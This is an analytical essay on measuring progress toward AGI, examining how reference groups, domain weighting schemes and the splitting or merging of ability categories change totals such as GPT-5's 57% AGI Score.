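A defender of the ten domains can reply that many of the missing abilities combine abilities already on the list. Negotiating takes language, memory, reasoning and an understanding of what the other person wants. If a system's scores on these determine how well it negotiates, a separate domain for negotiation would count the same abilities twice. DeepMind describes social cognition as a composite faculty.

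Listing the component abilities is not enough if a system can have all of them and still combine them badly. DeepMind gives this as its reason for including composite faculties. People may be a misleading guide to whether this can happen, because nearly everyone combines these abilities to some extent.

Researchers could test the reply by scoring many systems on the ten domains and on several different negotiation tasks. They would then fit an equation that predicts negotiation from the domain scores:

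predicted score = b₀ + b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + … + b₁₀s₁₀

Each s is a domain score, and the researchers estimate each b from the data. Suppose the equation predicts a score of 70% on each of three negotiation tasks for two new systems with identical domain scores. If one gets 72%, 69% and 71% and the other gets 50%, 52% and 48%, the second lacks something that the ten domains don't measure. If errors of that size are rare and don't repeat from task to task, the domains already capture negotiation well enough.

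An experiment that changes one part at a time would give stronger evidence. Haznitrama and colleagues did something close to this with the box-opening game. GPT-5 scored .631 when it saw only pictures and .989 when it also received the same information as text. They conclude that models struggle to manipulate information they already have. But the text also made the boxes easier to identify, so much of the difference could be due to poor vision, which is already on the list.

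Beaty and colleagues found that telling a model to be creative improved its results far more than switching on its reasoning mode, so creativity seems to be distinct from reasoning. But the instruction may only have specified the kind of answer the graders wanted, without drawing on a separate ability.

Nobody can yet run the broader test on the AGI Score, because the equation has eleven numbers to estimate and Hendrycks and colleagues have published domain scores for only two systems.

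## The human reference point: a well-educated adult or the population

After choosing a list of abilities, an evaluator must decide how good a system has to be at each one. The usual standard is "as good as a person", but people differ in ability, so the same answers can pass or fail depending on which people the system is compared with.

### Fixed standards and norms

A fixed standard sets a pass mark, and anyone who reaches it passes. A driving test works like this, and in principle every candidate could pass. IQ tests instead use a norm to compare people with one another. Test publishers set the average IQ at 100 and the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average, at 15:

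IQ = 100 + 15 × (score − average) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose people of a certain age answer an average of 36 out of 60 questions correctly, with a standard deviation of 6. Someone who answers 45 correctly has an IQ of 122.5, higher than about 93% of people that age. If the average rose to 42, the same 45 answers would give an IQ of 107.5. With a fixed pass mark of 48, this person would fail in both cases.

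A norm also depends on who is in the comparison group. *Have We Reached AGI?* (2024), which compares three chatbots with the average American, cites census figures for 2022 showing that 9% of American adults aged 25 and over had not finished high school and 37% had at least a bachelor's degree. A comparison group of university graduates would therefore leave out more than 60% of these adults.

The next table uses invented averages for a system that scores 44 on a test, with a standard deviation of 10 in every group.

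| Comparison group | Average score | Share of the group that the system beats |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 40 | 66% |
| Adults who finished high school | 41 | 62% |
| University graduates | 46 | 42% |

The system is above average in two of the groups and below average in the third, with the same 44 points.

### Three reference points

Hendrycks and colleagues measure a system against a well-educated adult. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* rates this approach highly for specifying its reference class precisely and comparing it with population norms. That rating is generous, because only the Raven's puzzles use a percentile from a human population. The tests of speed and fluency compare the system with the average or typical well-educated adult. Some benchmarks use a published figure for human accuracy, and others use a round number such as 80% or 90% with no human comparison.

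The other two reference points come from Google DeepMind. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades AI systems by comparing them with skilled adults.

| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
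| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

A "Competent AGI" must reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues think this level best matches many earlier ideas of AGI. In September 2023 they placed ChatGPT and its rivals one level lower, at Emerging.

The group of skilled adults changes from task to task. For writing in English, it includes only people who are literate and fluent in English. Suppose 10 adults in 1,000 can read Finnish, and a system translates Finnish better than five of them. The system is then at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, although it beats 995 of the 1,000. Comparing a system only with skilled adults keeps it from getting credit for beating people who never learned the skill. But hardly anyone is skilled at law, chemistry,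 chess and Finnish, so a system at the 50th percentile in all four has a wider range than almost any individual. Evaluators must also decide how much practice makes a person "skilled".

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* uses the same comparison group for every ability: a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. It requires this education because many real-world tasks need knowledge that people usually acquire by adulthood and through schooling. People and AI systems do the same tasks with the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and access to tools.

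The sample has to be large because small ones give unreliable percentiles. If a system's true position is the median, a sample of 100 people could easily put it anywhere from the 40th to the 60th percentile. With 1,000 people, the range shrinks to roughly the 47th to the 53rd. The top of the scale is harder to measure, since a sample of 100 contains only about one person above the 99th percentile. According to the framework, a stricter test would require a system to match the best person in the sample on every faculty, but the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to calculate.

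### How few people are above average at everything

Half of all people are above the median in any one ability, but far fewer are above it in ten abilities at once. If the ten abilities were independent, the proportion would be (½)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. Human abilities are correlated, so the combination is more common than that. If each pair correlates at .5 and the scores follow a normal distribution, the proportion is exactly 1 in 11.

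To see why, draw eleven random numbers from the same bell curve. Set one aside and subtract it from each of the other ten to get ten ability scores. Any two of these scores correlate at .5, because the number set aside accounts for half the variation in each. A score is above the median when the number it was made from is larger than the one set aside. All ten scores are above the median only if the number set aside is the smallest of the eleven, which happens one time in eleven.

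The table shows the share of people who would exceed other thresholds in all ten abilities.

| Threshold in every ability | Abilities correlated at .5 | Independent abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 75% | 60% |
| 25th percentile | 31% | 6% |
| 50th percentile | 9%, or 1 in 11 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 90th percentile | About 1 in 620 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 99th percentile | About 1 in 100,000 | Effectively nobody |

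The true correlations are uncertain. McGrew's hierarchical analysis of 46 tests implies correlations of about .7 to .8 between six of the broad abilities. If all ten abilities correlated with each other at .75, one person in five would be above the median in all of them. Measurement error would make test scores correlate less than the underlying abilities.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* treats scoring below the human median in any of its ten faculties as a significant weakness. If scores on the faculties correlated at .5 with one another, ten people in eleven would have at least one such weakness. The framework also claims that a system that lags behind humans in any faculty could not match the generality of human intelligence. This is reasonable if "human intelligence" means what people can do collectively, but most individuals would fail the same test.

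There is still a case for demanding more of a machine than of a person. Someone who is bad at mental rotation can avoid jobs that require it, while a company may sell the same model for every kind of job.

Morris and colleagues allow for some human unevenness by requiring a system to reach a given level on most tasks rather than all. They expect the required share to be very high but probably not 100%, because people are also inconsistent across tasks and are still generally intelligent. In the eleven-number example, a person is equally likely to be above the median in any number of abilities from zero to ten. Three people in eleven would therefore be above the median in at least eight abilities, compared with one in eleven in all ten.

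The LessWrong post *if your agi definition excludes most humans it sucks* argues that any definition of general intelligence should include at least the average human, and probably most humans. Under the table's assumptions, the threshold would have to be as low as the 5th percentile for three-quarters of people to clear it in all ten abilities. The post also suggests calling a system "strong AGI" if it can do everything the average person can do on a computer, and "weak AGI" if it has human-level reasoning, even if it lacks long-term memory or perception.

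### Whether a person would score 100%

Hendrycks and colleagues report no human scores, and there seems to be no published record of anyone taking the full ten-domain test. Human results on the separate benchmarks can't substitute for one because different people took each benchmark. Human accuracy is 86% on the logic puzzles and 87.5% on one of the theory-of-mind benchmarks, but these figures don't show how many people would reach both scores.

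Even without such data, the scoring rules limit people's average score. The ten speed tests and six fluency tests are worth one point each, which a system earns by matching the average or typical well-educated adult. If the average is close to the median, about half of well-educated adults would fail each test. The group would lose about eight of the 16 points on average, so its mean total could not be much above 92%. If each pair of the 16 scores correlated at .5, only one well-educated adult in 17 would pass all 16 tests.

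Some of the other requirements are also difficult for people:

- The top exam grades needed for science often put a pupil at about the 80th percentile or better among those who take the exam, as Hendrycks and colleagues note.
- Many lawyers and historians would lose points on the competition algebra, undergraduate probability and advanced calculus.
- One memory test asks for a set of 10 to 20 words after two days' worth of experiences, with at least 90% of the words recalled and few wrong ones added.
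- One of the points for visual generation requires making a short video, such as a grizzly bear catching a fish. A person with only a pencil could not earn it.

People would consider a blind professor generally intelligent, even though the professor would lose at least 16 points without adapted tests: ten for visual processing, four for visual working memory and two for Raven's puzzles shown as pictures.

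*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* compares machine scores with a human baseline of 95.70. If that figure is on the same scale as the AGI Score, it is higher than the average well-educated adult could score under the speed and fluency rules. A single number also can't show how many people would score 100% or where the others would lose points.

Hendrycks and colleagues say they test capabilities that well-educated people frequently have, not the combined knowledge of all such people. However, a score of 100% requires mastery of everything tested. Each capability may well be common, but few people are likely to have all of them at the required level.

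A score of 100% is therefore stronger evidence that a system is as general as a person than a lower score is that it isn't. *a bad definition of agi*, another LessWrong post, describes the test as so broad that anything scoring 100% would have to be as cognitively versatile as a human. But a system could be that versatile and still score lower. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* concludes that the systems tested in 2025 did not qualify as AGI because the definition requires parity across the whole profile. Most well-educated adults would probably fail for the same reason.

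### What the ceiling does

Ability beyond the pass marks earns no extra credit, so exceptional mathematics is worth the same ten points as proficient mathematics. This cap prevents a system from reaching a high total through one ability alone, as a pocket calculator otherwise could through arithmetic. Suppose an evaluator divides a system's performance by the reference adult's and averages the results over two domains. A system that is ten times as good as the adult at mathematics and half as good at memory scores 1,000% and 50%, for an average of 525%. Capping each domain at 100% lowers the average to 75%.

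The drawback is that the score can't distinguish a human-level ability from a superhuman one. Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence separately, as greatly exceeding people in virtually all domains. Morris and colleagues distinguish more degrees of ability by adding levels above Competent.

Percentiles have a ceiling too. If a system beats everyone in a sample of 1,000 people, its percentile doesn't show whether it won narrowly or by a wide margin. To track progress beyond that point, an evaluator has to report raw results, such as the number of problems solved.

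### Language and culture

The sample questions in the AGI Score assume the test-taker knows English and American culture. In one, the test-taker hears the start of "White Christmas" and has to give the next word. In another, they have to name the president of the United States. English usage is worth three points. A well-educated Vietnamese adult who speaks no English would lose most of the ten points for reading and writing if the grader used these questions unchanged.

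Some of the bias is easy to avoid. Top grades in any two of four history subjects earn full marks for history, so nobody has to know American history. A grader can also write new questions about popular culture. Language tests are harder to adapt. Listing words that rhyme with "tone" makes no sense in Vietnamese, and a replacement task might be easier or harder, so it would need new human results.

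*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* requires a system to show reading and listening comprehension in only one language. It counts learning a new language under learning, and the number of languages a system already knows under knowledge. This is fairer to people who speak one language, but a system that scores high on comprehension in English may still understand Vietnamese poorly.

### Norms that change over time

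Average scores on intelligence tests rose in many countries during the twentieth century, by roughly three IQ points a decade. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn. The gains were especially large on Raven's matrices. Scores in some countries have since levelled off or fallen. Test publishers collect new norms periodically to keep the average at 100.

Old norms can overstate how well an AI system compares with people today. Suppose the norms are 20 years old and people have gained three IQ points a decade since then. A system with an IQ of 100 on the old norms would have an IQ of 94 on new ones, which puts it at the 34th percentile rather than the 50th. A system exactly at the 90th percentile would fall to about the 81st. On the AGI Score's Raven's test, it would then lose one point for the pictures and one for the verbal descriptions, although it solved the same puzzles.

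A fixed standard doesn't have this problem, because the same answers to the same questions earn the same marks in any year. But a pass mark set in 2025 may no longer represent a well-educated adult in 2045, particularly if schools teach different things by then.

Access to tools could shift human norms much faster. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people in the comparison group should be allowed to use tools, including AI. Their example is a self-driving car, which they might compare with a person driving a car with modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative. But if people could use the latest AI model on every task, each new release would raise the human baseline and lower the percentiles of older systems.

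### What each reference point is good for

A fixed standard is the most useful for tracking a system's successors over several years, as long as graders keep the questions equally difficult. It is also the easiest to apply, because nobody has to test a new group of people. But it can't show how unusual a score would be for a person unless someone also collects human results.

Percentiles of skilled adults are suitable for decisions about particular kinds of work. A translation agency, for example, needs to know how a system compares with translators, not with people who don't speak the language. They are less suitable for judging whether a system has the range of an individual, because the comparison group changes from task to task.

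A representative sample is the best basis for claiming that a system has human-level cognition in general. If the same people take every test, researchers can see which combinations of abilities occur in real individuals instead of assuming a correlation of .5. They could also check a proposed AGI threshold by counting how many people in the sample meet it. If only one person in 50 does, the threshold describes exceptional all-round ability rather than ordinary human intelligence.

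GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage is far below the usual human range, whichever of these groups an evaluator chooses. Many well-educated adults couldn't repeat a limerick word for word after two days, but nearly all could describe the plot of a film they had watched.

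## Equal weights, g-loadings or predictive validity

GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage, so its total score depends on how much each domain counts. Evaluators can weight domains equally, by how closely they relate to g in people, or by how well they predict an outcome such as success at school or work.

### Equal weights

Hendrycks and colleagues give each domain 10% to prioritise breadth. A system that is excellent at mathematics and hopeless at everything else shouldn't score close to 100%, and with equal weights mathematics can contribute only ten points. This is a good reason to give every domain some weight and no domain too much, but it doesn't justify 10% specifically, because weights anywhere between 5% and 15% would also keep one domain from dominating.

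Equal weights can also be a response to ignorance. If nobody knows whether memory matters more than hearing in a machine, choosing unequal weights assumes knowledge that nobody has. But choosing equal weights still means treating full marks for hearing as worth exactly as much as full marks for memory. Each domain's weight also depends on how many domains are listed, since equal weighting across eleven would give each about 9%.

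People who disagree about weights may still accept equal ones as a compromise. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a dispute in Denver, where the police wanted a new handgun bullet and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Two psychologists, Hammond and Adelman, asked the policymakers what mattered to them, then had ballistics experts rate each bullet on its power to stop an attacker, the injury it caused and the danger to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the psychologists suggested equal ones. Equal weights led them to a bullet that was better than the existing one on all three counts, and the city council accepted it. No choice of weights could have favoured the old bullet, which probably made the compromise easier.

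### Weights based on g

An evaluator who thinks the total should estimate general ability can take the weights from factor analysis. The simplest model has one factor:

xᵢ = λᵢg + eᵢ

Here xᵢ is a person's score in domain i, measured in standard deviations from the average, λᵢ is the domain's loading on g, and eᵢ is the part of the score specific to that domain, including measurement error. The variance of eᵢ is 1 − λᵢ².

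One option is to weight each domain in proportion to its g-loading. Two domains that load .80 and .40 would then get weights of 67% and 33%.

Factor-score weights are instead proportional to λ/(1 − λ²), which gives the most precise estimate of g under this model. Dividing a score x by its loading λ gives an estimate of g with an error variance of (1 − λ²)/λ². The most precise average of several such estimates weights each by the inverse of its error variance, so each score contributes in proportion to λ²/(1 − λ²) × x/λ = x × λ/(1 − λ²). Loadings of .80 and .40 give 2.22 and 0.48, or weights of 82% and 18%.

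Factor-score weights are very sensitive to loadings near 1. In McGrew's hierarchical analysis, fluid reasoning loaded .83 on g, which gives it a weight of 2.7 before rescaling. *Beyond Individual Tests* (Caemmerer, Scudder and colleagues, 2024) uses the six-battery model, based on people aged 6 to 18, that McGrew cites in support of CHC theory. In that model, fluid reasoning loaded .99, which gives it a weight of 49.7, more than 18 times as large.

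McGrew's battery included many tests of reading, writing and mathematics, and knowledge came out closest to g, while the model used by Caemmerer and colleagues drew only on intelligence tests. Which ability comes out closest to g therefore depends partly on the tests in the analysis.

Both kinds of weight also require a g worth estimating, which Horn would have disputed.

### Weights based on outcomes

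Schools and employers use test scores to predict outcomes such as grades or job performance. A researcher can measure the abilities and the outcome in many people and use regression to find the weights that predict the outcome best. The equation has the same form as the one for predicting negotiation from domain scores, and each weight is the change in the predicted outcome when one ability rises by one unit and the others stay the same. Suppose two abilities correlate at .50 with each other, and at .60 and .50 with school grades. With all scores in standard deviations, the best weights are .47 and .27. The second ability's weight is well below its .50 correlation with grades because part of that correlation comes from what it shares with the first.

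In people, g accounts for most of what ability tests can predict about school. According to Caemmerer and colleagues, it explains more than half of the variation in achievement test scores and more than a quarter of the variation in school grades, and specific abilities predict both less well. In their own data, a difference of one standard deviation in g went with a difference of .75 standard deviations in basic reading, so g accounted for 56% of the variation. A model with separate paths from knowledge, working memory and learning efficiency fitted better. Knowledge had the largest direct effect, at .40, and the effects of visual processing and speed were too small to distinguish from zero. In studies of American military recruits in the 1990s, specific abilities similarly added only a little to predictions of job performance from g.

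Weights based on predictive validity depend on the outcome being predicted. *Toward a Consensus Model of Cognitive–Reading Achievement Relations Using Meta-Structural Equation Modeling* reviews earlier studies and cites correlations with reading and writing of .85 for knowledge, .62 for long-term storage, .45 for short-term memory, .37 for auditory processing and .25 for speed. Using these as rough weights would make knowledge count more than three times as much as speed. Speed would presumably count for more in predicting performance at a job such as sorting parcels under time pressure.

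### Why the weights often matter little for people

Dawes gives the best-known statistical defence of equal weights. He compared ways of predicting how the psychology faculty at the University of Oregon would later rate its graduate students. The admissions committee's own ratings correlated .19 with the later ones. A regression on test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of the student's previous college, fitted to half of the students and tested on the other half, gave predictions that correlated .38. Weighting the same three measures equally raised the correlation to .48.

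Regression did worse here because it fits chance features of a particular sample along with the real pattern. Equal weights avoid this problem because they aren't estimated from the data, but they don't always predict better. When psychologists used eleven questionnaire scores to predict whether 861 psychiatric patients would receive a diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis, the regression predictions correlated .46 with the diagnosis on new cases, compared with .34 for equal weights.

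The best possible weights often predict only slightly better than equal ones. In the school grades example, predictions with weights of .47 and .27 correlate .643 with grades, and an equally weighted sum correlates .635. Dawes uses the term "flat maximum" to mean that small changes to the best weights hardly affect the predictions.

Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, estimated how much explained variance is lost by weighting predictors equally. He assumed k uncorrelated predictors whose correct weights are uniformly distributed between .25 and .75, and concluded that giving them all a weight of .50 would lose less than k/96 of the variance on average. His figure is too low by a factor of two. A uniform distribution half a unit wide has a variance of 1/48, so the expected loss is k/48, or about 4% of the variance for two predictors. This loss is still small, and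 equal weights don't have to be estimated.

The general result behind these findings comes from the statistician Samuel Wilks's 1938 paper, *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables*. As Wainer summarises it, almost any two weighted sums of the same variables give nearly the same predictions if there are enough variables and they correlate positively.

For equally correlated abilities, the size of this effect follows from a short calculation. Let every pair of abilities correlate at ρ, with all scores in standard deviations, and let u and v be two sets of weights that each sum to 1. The covariance of the two weighted sums adds up uᵢvⱼ times the correlation between abilities i and j, for every i and j. Each ability correlates perfectly with itself, which contributes Σuᵢvᵢ. The products uᵢvⱼ sum to 1 altogether, so pairs of different abilities contribute ρ(1 − Σuᵢvᵢ).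 The covariance is therefore ρ + (1 − ρ)Σuᵢvᵢ. The two variances follow in the same way, and the correlation between the weighted sums is

r = [ρ + (1 − ρ)Σuᵢvᵢ] / √([ρ + (1 − ρ)Σuᵢ²] × [ρ + (1 − ρ)Σvᵢ²])

Suppose one evaluator gives ten abilities equal weights (uᵢ) of 10%, and another gives one ability 40% and the other nine 6.7% each (vᵢ). Then Σuᵢvᵢ and Σuᵢ² are both .10, and Σvᵢ² is .20. If the ability scores are standardized and every pair correlates at ρ = .5, the two evaluators' total scores correlate at .55/√(.55 × .60), or .96. If ρ = 0, they correlate at .10/√(.10 × .20), or .71.

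The next table also shows how often the two evaluators would rank two randomly chosen people in the same order, if scores are normally distributed. The last column replaces the second evaluator with one who counts only a single ability.

| Correlation between abilities | Equal weights against 40% on one | Pairs of people in the same order | Equal weights against 100% on one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .71 | 75% | .32 |
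| .25 | .90 | 86% | .57 |
| .50 | .96 | 91% | .74 |
| .75 | .98 | 94% | .88 |

Human broad abilities mostly belong in the lower half of this table. *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals*, for example, reports correlations of .53 to .83 between visual processing, short-term memory and speed. An employer who ranks applicants on tests of such abilities therefore has little reason to worry about the weights. *In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) makes the slightly stronger claim that the rank order remains almost constant when the weights change. At a correlation of .50, about one pair of applicants in eleven would still swap places, which matters to applicants near a cut-off.

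An evaluator also has to put the scores on a comparable scale before adding them. Dawes warns that adding raw admission test scores to college grades would be nonsensical, because test scores run into the hundreds and grades stop at 4. The AGI Score's domains all run from 0 to 10, but a shared range doesn't give them equal standard deviations. If the standard deviation of people's scores were four times as large in one domain as in another, the first would have four times as much influence on their ranking, even with a weight of 10% for each.

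### Ranking and level

A high correlation between two totals doesn't mean that the totals are close. Here are three invented people with scores in two domains.

| | Knowledge | Memory | Total with 50% and 50% | Total with 80% and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | 50% | 70% | 82% |
| Ben | 80% | 40% | 60% | 72% |
| Carla | 70% | 30% | 50% | 62% |

The two totals correlate perfectly and put the three people in the same order, but everyone gains 12 points from the second set of weights. If the pass mark were 70%, only Ann would pass with equal weights, but Ben would also pass with the second set.

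When critics objected to his use of correlations, Dawes answered that they were treating the problem as one of absolute choice, whereas most social decisions involve picking the best of several options. Wainer also had relative prediction in mind. The AGI Score compares a system with a fixed 100%, which is an absolute comparison, so Dawes's and Wainer's results can't justify the claim that GPT-5 is 57% of the way to AGI.

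The weights don't affect whether a system counts as AGI by this definition, which requires a score of 100%. As long as every domain has some weight and no domain can exceed full marks, a system reaches 100% only by getting full marks in all ten. For systems that fall short, the weights affect how far they seem to be from AGI.

### Rescoring GPT-4 and GPT-5

The table below applies g-based weights to the published domain scores. The loadings are invented but plausible for people, with reasoning loading highest on g and speed lowest.

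| Domain | Loading | Equal weight | Proportional weight | Factor-score weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | .95 | 10% | 12.4% | 38.3% |
| Reading and writing | .80 | 10% | 10.5% | 8.7% |
| Mathematics | .80 | 10% | 10.5% | 8.7% |
| Speed | .60 | 10% | 7.8% | 3.7% |
| Each of the other six | .75 | 10% | 9.8% | 6.7% |
| **GPT-5's total** | | **57%** | **58%** | **64%** |
| **GPT-4's total** | | **27%** | **27%** | **19%** |

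Weights proportional to the g-loadings barely change either model's total because the loadings are similar. Factor-score weights give reasoning almost two-fifths of the total, which helps GPT-5, which scores seven out of ten on reasoning, and hurts GPT-4, which scores zero. This change in weights alone widens the gap between the two models from 30 points to 44.

McGrew's published loadings allow a similar test without invented numbers, but only for six domains: knowledge (.89), reading and writing (.88), mathematics (.88), working memory (.85), reasoning (.83) and learning efficiency (.83), the closest match to memory storage. On these six, GPT-5 averages 67% with either equal or proportional weights and 72% with factor-score weights. GPT-4 averages 39% with factor-score weights.

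If the evaluator replaces McGrew's loading for reasoning with the .99 from Caemmerer and colleagues and keeps the other five, reasoning accounts for 74% of the total weight. GPT-5's score barely changes, from 72% to 71%, but GPT-4's falls from 39% to 12%. Both loadings come from large, careful studies of young people, not machines.

GPT-5 stays ahead of GPT-4 under all of these schemes because it equals or beats GPT-4 in all ten domains. No set of non-negative weights could put GPT-4 ahead, and the two models would tie only if all the weight went to memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, where their scores are equal. GPT-5 also equals or beats GPT-4 on every published part of each domain, so redistributing points within the domains couldn't reverse the order either.

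GPT-5's total score depends much more on the weights. Counting only memory storage would give it 0%, counting only mathematics would give it 100%, and mixing the two could give any score in between. Few people would defend such extreme weights, so the next table shows the range of possible scores under increasingly tight limits on the weights.

| Permitted weight for each domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
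|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0% to 100% | 0% to 80% | 0% to 100% |
| At least 5% | 14% to 54% | 29% to 79% |
| Between 5% and 15% | 16% to 39% | 44% to 71% |
| Between 8% and 12% | 22% to 32% | 52% to 62% |

If each ability's weight can vary between 5% and 15%, GPT-5 still scores higher than GPT-4, even when GPT-5 is scored with its least favourable weights and GPT-4 with its most favourable. But GPT-5's total, which is 57% with equal weights, could be anywhere from 44% to 71%.

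The ranking of two models can depend on the weights when each leads in some domain. The evenly skilled model imagined earlier, with six points in seven domains and five in the other three, ties with GPT-5 under equal weights and scores between 50% and 60% under any weights. The factor-score weights in the first table put GPT-5 ahead, at 64%. If memory storage counts for 30% and the other nine domains share the rest equally, GPT-5 drops to 44% and falls behind. Pairs like this are likely to become more common as companies build models with different strengths.

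### Whether human weights apply to machines

Using human g-loadings to weight a machine's scores assumes that the same factor model applies to the machine. Existing evidence on measurement invariance gives little support for that assumption. If it doesn't hold, λ/(1 − λ²) is the best weight for estimating a quantity that the machine may not have. Loadings estimated from AI models would at least describe the right population, but evaluators would still have to decide whether a loading should determine a weight.

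A loading measures how closely differences in one ability go together with differences in others, not how much people need that ability. People with severe amnesia can have a normal IQ, yet they may be unable to live alone because they forget what happened an hour ago. Memory storage could therefore have a modest loading in healthy people and still be indispensable. Factor analysis also tends to miss abilities that nearly everyone has, such as remembering the plot of a film, so weights based on loadings could give little importance to memory storage, the domain in which GPT-5 does worst.

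People have practical reasons to care about outcomes, which makes them look like a better source of weights, but a regression on schoolchildren describes how abilities contribute to reading in children. Long-term storage has the second-highest of the five correlations with reading and writing listed above, yet GPT-5 gets full marks for reading and writing and no points for storage. A child who couldn't store new memories could hardly have learned to read. GPT-5 acquired its skill in training, before anyone tested its memory, so the human relationship between storage and reading doesn't apply to it.

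Researchers could instead measure outcomes for machines, such as the share of office tasks that each model completes without help, and regress those on the domain scores. The resulting weights would be well justified for predicting office work. Dawes reports that regression weights need about 15 to 20 cases per predictor before they beat equal weights on new data. Ten domains would therefore require 150 to 200 systems, ideally not closely related to each other, but Hendrycks and colleagues have published domain scores for only two.

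More data wouldn't settle how to weight the abilities in the definition itself. Dawes defends equal weights even for outcomes that nobody can measure yet, such as a student's professional fulfilment decades later, but he still assumes there is an outcome to predict. Hendrycks and colleagues are defining AGI rather than predicting something else, and they say their score is not a direct predictor of automation. Their weights are a judgement about how much each ability should count towards general intelligence, so they can't be wrong in the way a bad forecast is.

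*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that judgements like this should also be examined for who wrote the definition, who may revise it and who benefits from a particular verdict. A company that had already seen GPT-5's domain scores could choose the factor-score weights, report 64% and cite a respectable statistical tradition. A rival could weight memory more heavily and report 44%. Evaluators can guard against this by fixing the weights before they test any system and publishing the range of totals that other reasonable weights would give.

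## How splitting or merging categories changes the score

An evaluator who commits to weighting domains equally before testing a system can still change its total score by changing the list of domains. Splitting memory into more domains gives memory more weight, even though nobody has decided that memory matters more.

### The splitting rule

Suppose a system's scores on n domains, each marked out of 10, add up to T. An evaluator then replaces one domain, in which the system scores s, with m domains in which it also scores s. The sum used to include s once and now includes it m times, and there are m − 1 more domains to divide by:

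new average = [T + (m − 1)s] / (n + m − 1)

Subtracting the old average, A = T/n, gives the change:

change = (m − 1)(s − A) / (n + m − 1)

Splitting a domain raises the total score if the system does better in that domain than on average, and lowers it if the system does worse. Suppose there are n equally weighted domains, and one where the system scores s is split into m equally weighted parts whose scores average s. The original domain's weight then rises from 1/n to m/(n + m − 1), so an evaluator can bring the total as close to s as they like by increasing m.

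GPT-5's scores total T = 57 across n = 10 domains, each marked out of 10. Memory storage has three parts in the AGI Score, and GPT-5 scores zero on all of them. Making each part a separate domain lowers the average from 57% to 57/12, or 47.5%, and raises the weight of storage from 10% to 25%. GPT-5 has full marks in all five branches of mathematics, so making each branch a domain instead raises the average to (57 + 40)/14, or 69.3%.

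An evaluator can also merge several domains into one and give it their average score. GPT-5's 0 for memory storage and 4 for retrieval would become a single 2, leaving 55 of 90 points across nine domains, or 61.1%.

| List | Domains | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 10 | 27.0% | 57.0% |
| Memory storage split into its three parts | 12 | 22.5% | 47.5% |
| Mathematics split into its five parts | 14 | 30.7% | 69.3% |
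| Memory storage and retrieval merged | 9 | 27.8% | 61.1% |
| Knowledge, literacy and mathematics merged | 8 | 18.8% | 47.1% |
| Every part of every domain separate | 47 | 27.0% | 53.7% |

GPT-5's total varies by 22 points across the rows, even though every row weights its domains equally and uses the same answers. GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 in every row, as it does when the weights change.

The last row comes close to the published totals mostly by luck. Hendrycks and colleagues divide speed into ten parts and memory retrieval into two, so weighting all 47 domains equally makes speed 21% of the total and retrieval 4%. Moving a mouse pointer then counts as much as avoiding hallucination. GPT-5 loses points from the extra weight on speed but gains points because the weight on memory storage falls from 10% to 6%.

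When two models have different strengths, which one scores higher can depend on how the categories are split. The evenly skilled model from earlier ties with GPT-5 at 57%. If it has six points in mathematics and five in storage, GPT-5 leads by 69% to 58% when mathematics is split and trails by 48% to 56% when storage is split.

If the parts have different scores, the evaluator subtracts s from T and adds the scores of the parts, so the total also depends on how the category is divided. For example, CHC theory's older list has three kinds of speed. GPT-5 passes three of the five tests of processing speed and none of the four tests of reaction and decision speed. It also fails the pointer test, which is the closest to psychomotor speed. The three domain scores are therefore 6, 0 and 0, and the total falls to 50%.

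Dividing speed differently would raise GPT-5's total score to 58%. McGrew at first separated speed on school-type tasks, defined by timed tests of reading, mathematics and writing, from speed on simple cognitive tasks. GPT-5 passes only those three speed tests, so it would score 10 on school-type speed and 0 on the other speed category.

### Changes in CHC theory's own categories

CHC theory used to treat long-term memory as one broad ability, called long-term storage and retrieval. Schneider and McGrew argued in 2018 that it is better understood as two (Caemmerer, 2020). Learning efficiency is how well a person stores new information, and retrieval fluency is how readily they recall what they already know. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* describes CHC theory as a continually evolving taxonomy and attributes the change to evidence suggesting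 that the two were distinct broad abilities.

Human test scores show why someone might separate retrieval fluency from learning efficiency. *Evidence of Validity for a Newly Developed Digital Cognitive Test Battery* reports that retrieval fluency correlates at .53 with learning efficiency but at .78 with processing speed. On those figures, an analyst who wanted fewer categories would merge retrieval with speed before merging it with learning. The split is still open to dispute, because the network analysis by McGrew and colleagues that supported it also raised questions about the measurement and validity of learning efficiency.

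Categories other than memory have also changed. According to *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age*, an article about ageing judges, working memory capacity was once classed as a narrow ability and is now classed as a broad one. A recent diagram of the theory has 17 broad abilities, three of them unconfirmed, and leading experts think the evidence may support as many as 20. *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations*, a 2026 meta-analysis, also counts 17 but uses only nine.

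An evaluator who used the older view of memory and kept the other domains the same would have given GPT-5 61%, rather than the 57% it gets under the 2018 revision. Schneider and McGrew split long-term memory into two domains to describe differences between people more accurately. Their argument doesn't imply that long-term memory deserves twice as much weight in a definition of intelligence, but weighting every domain equally gives it that weight.

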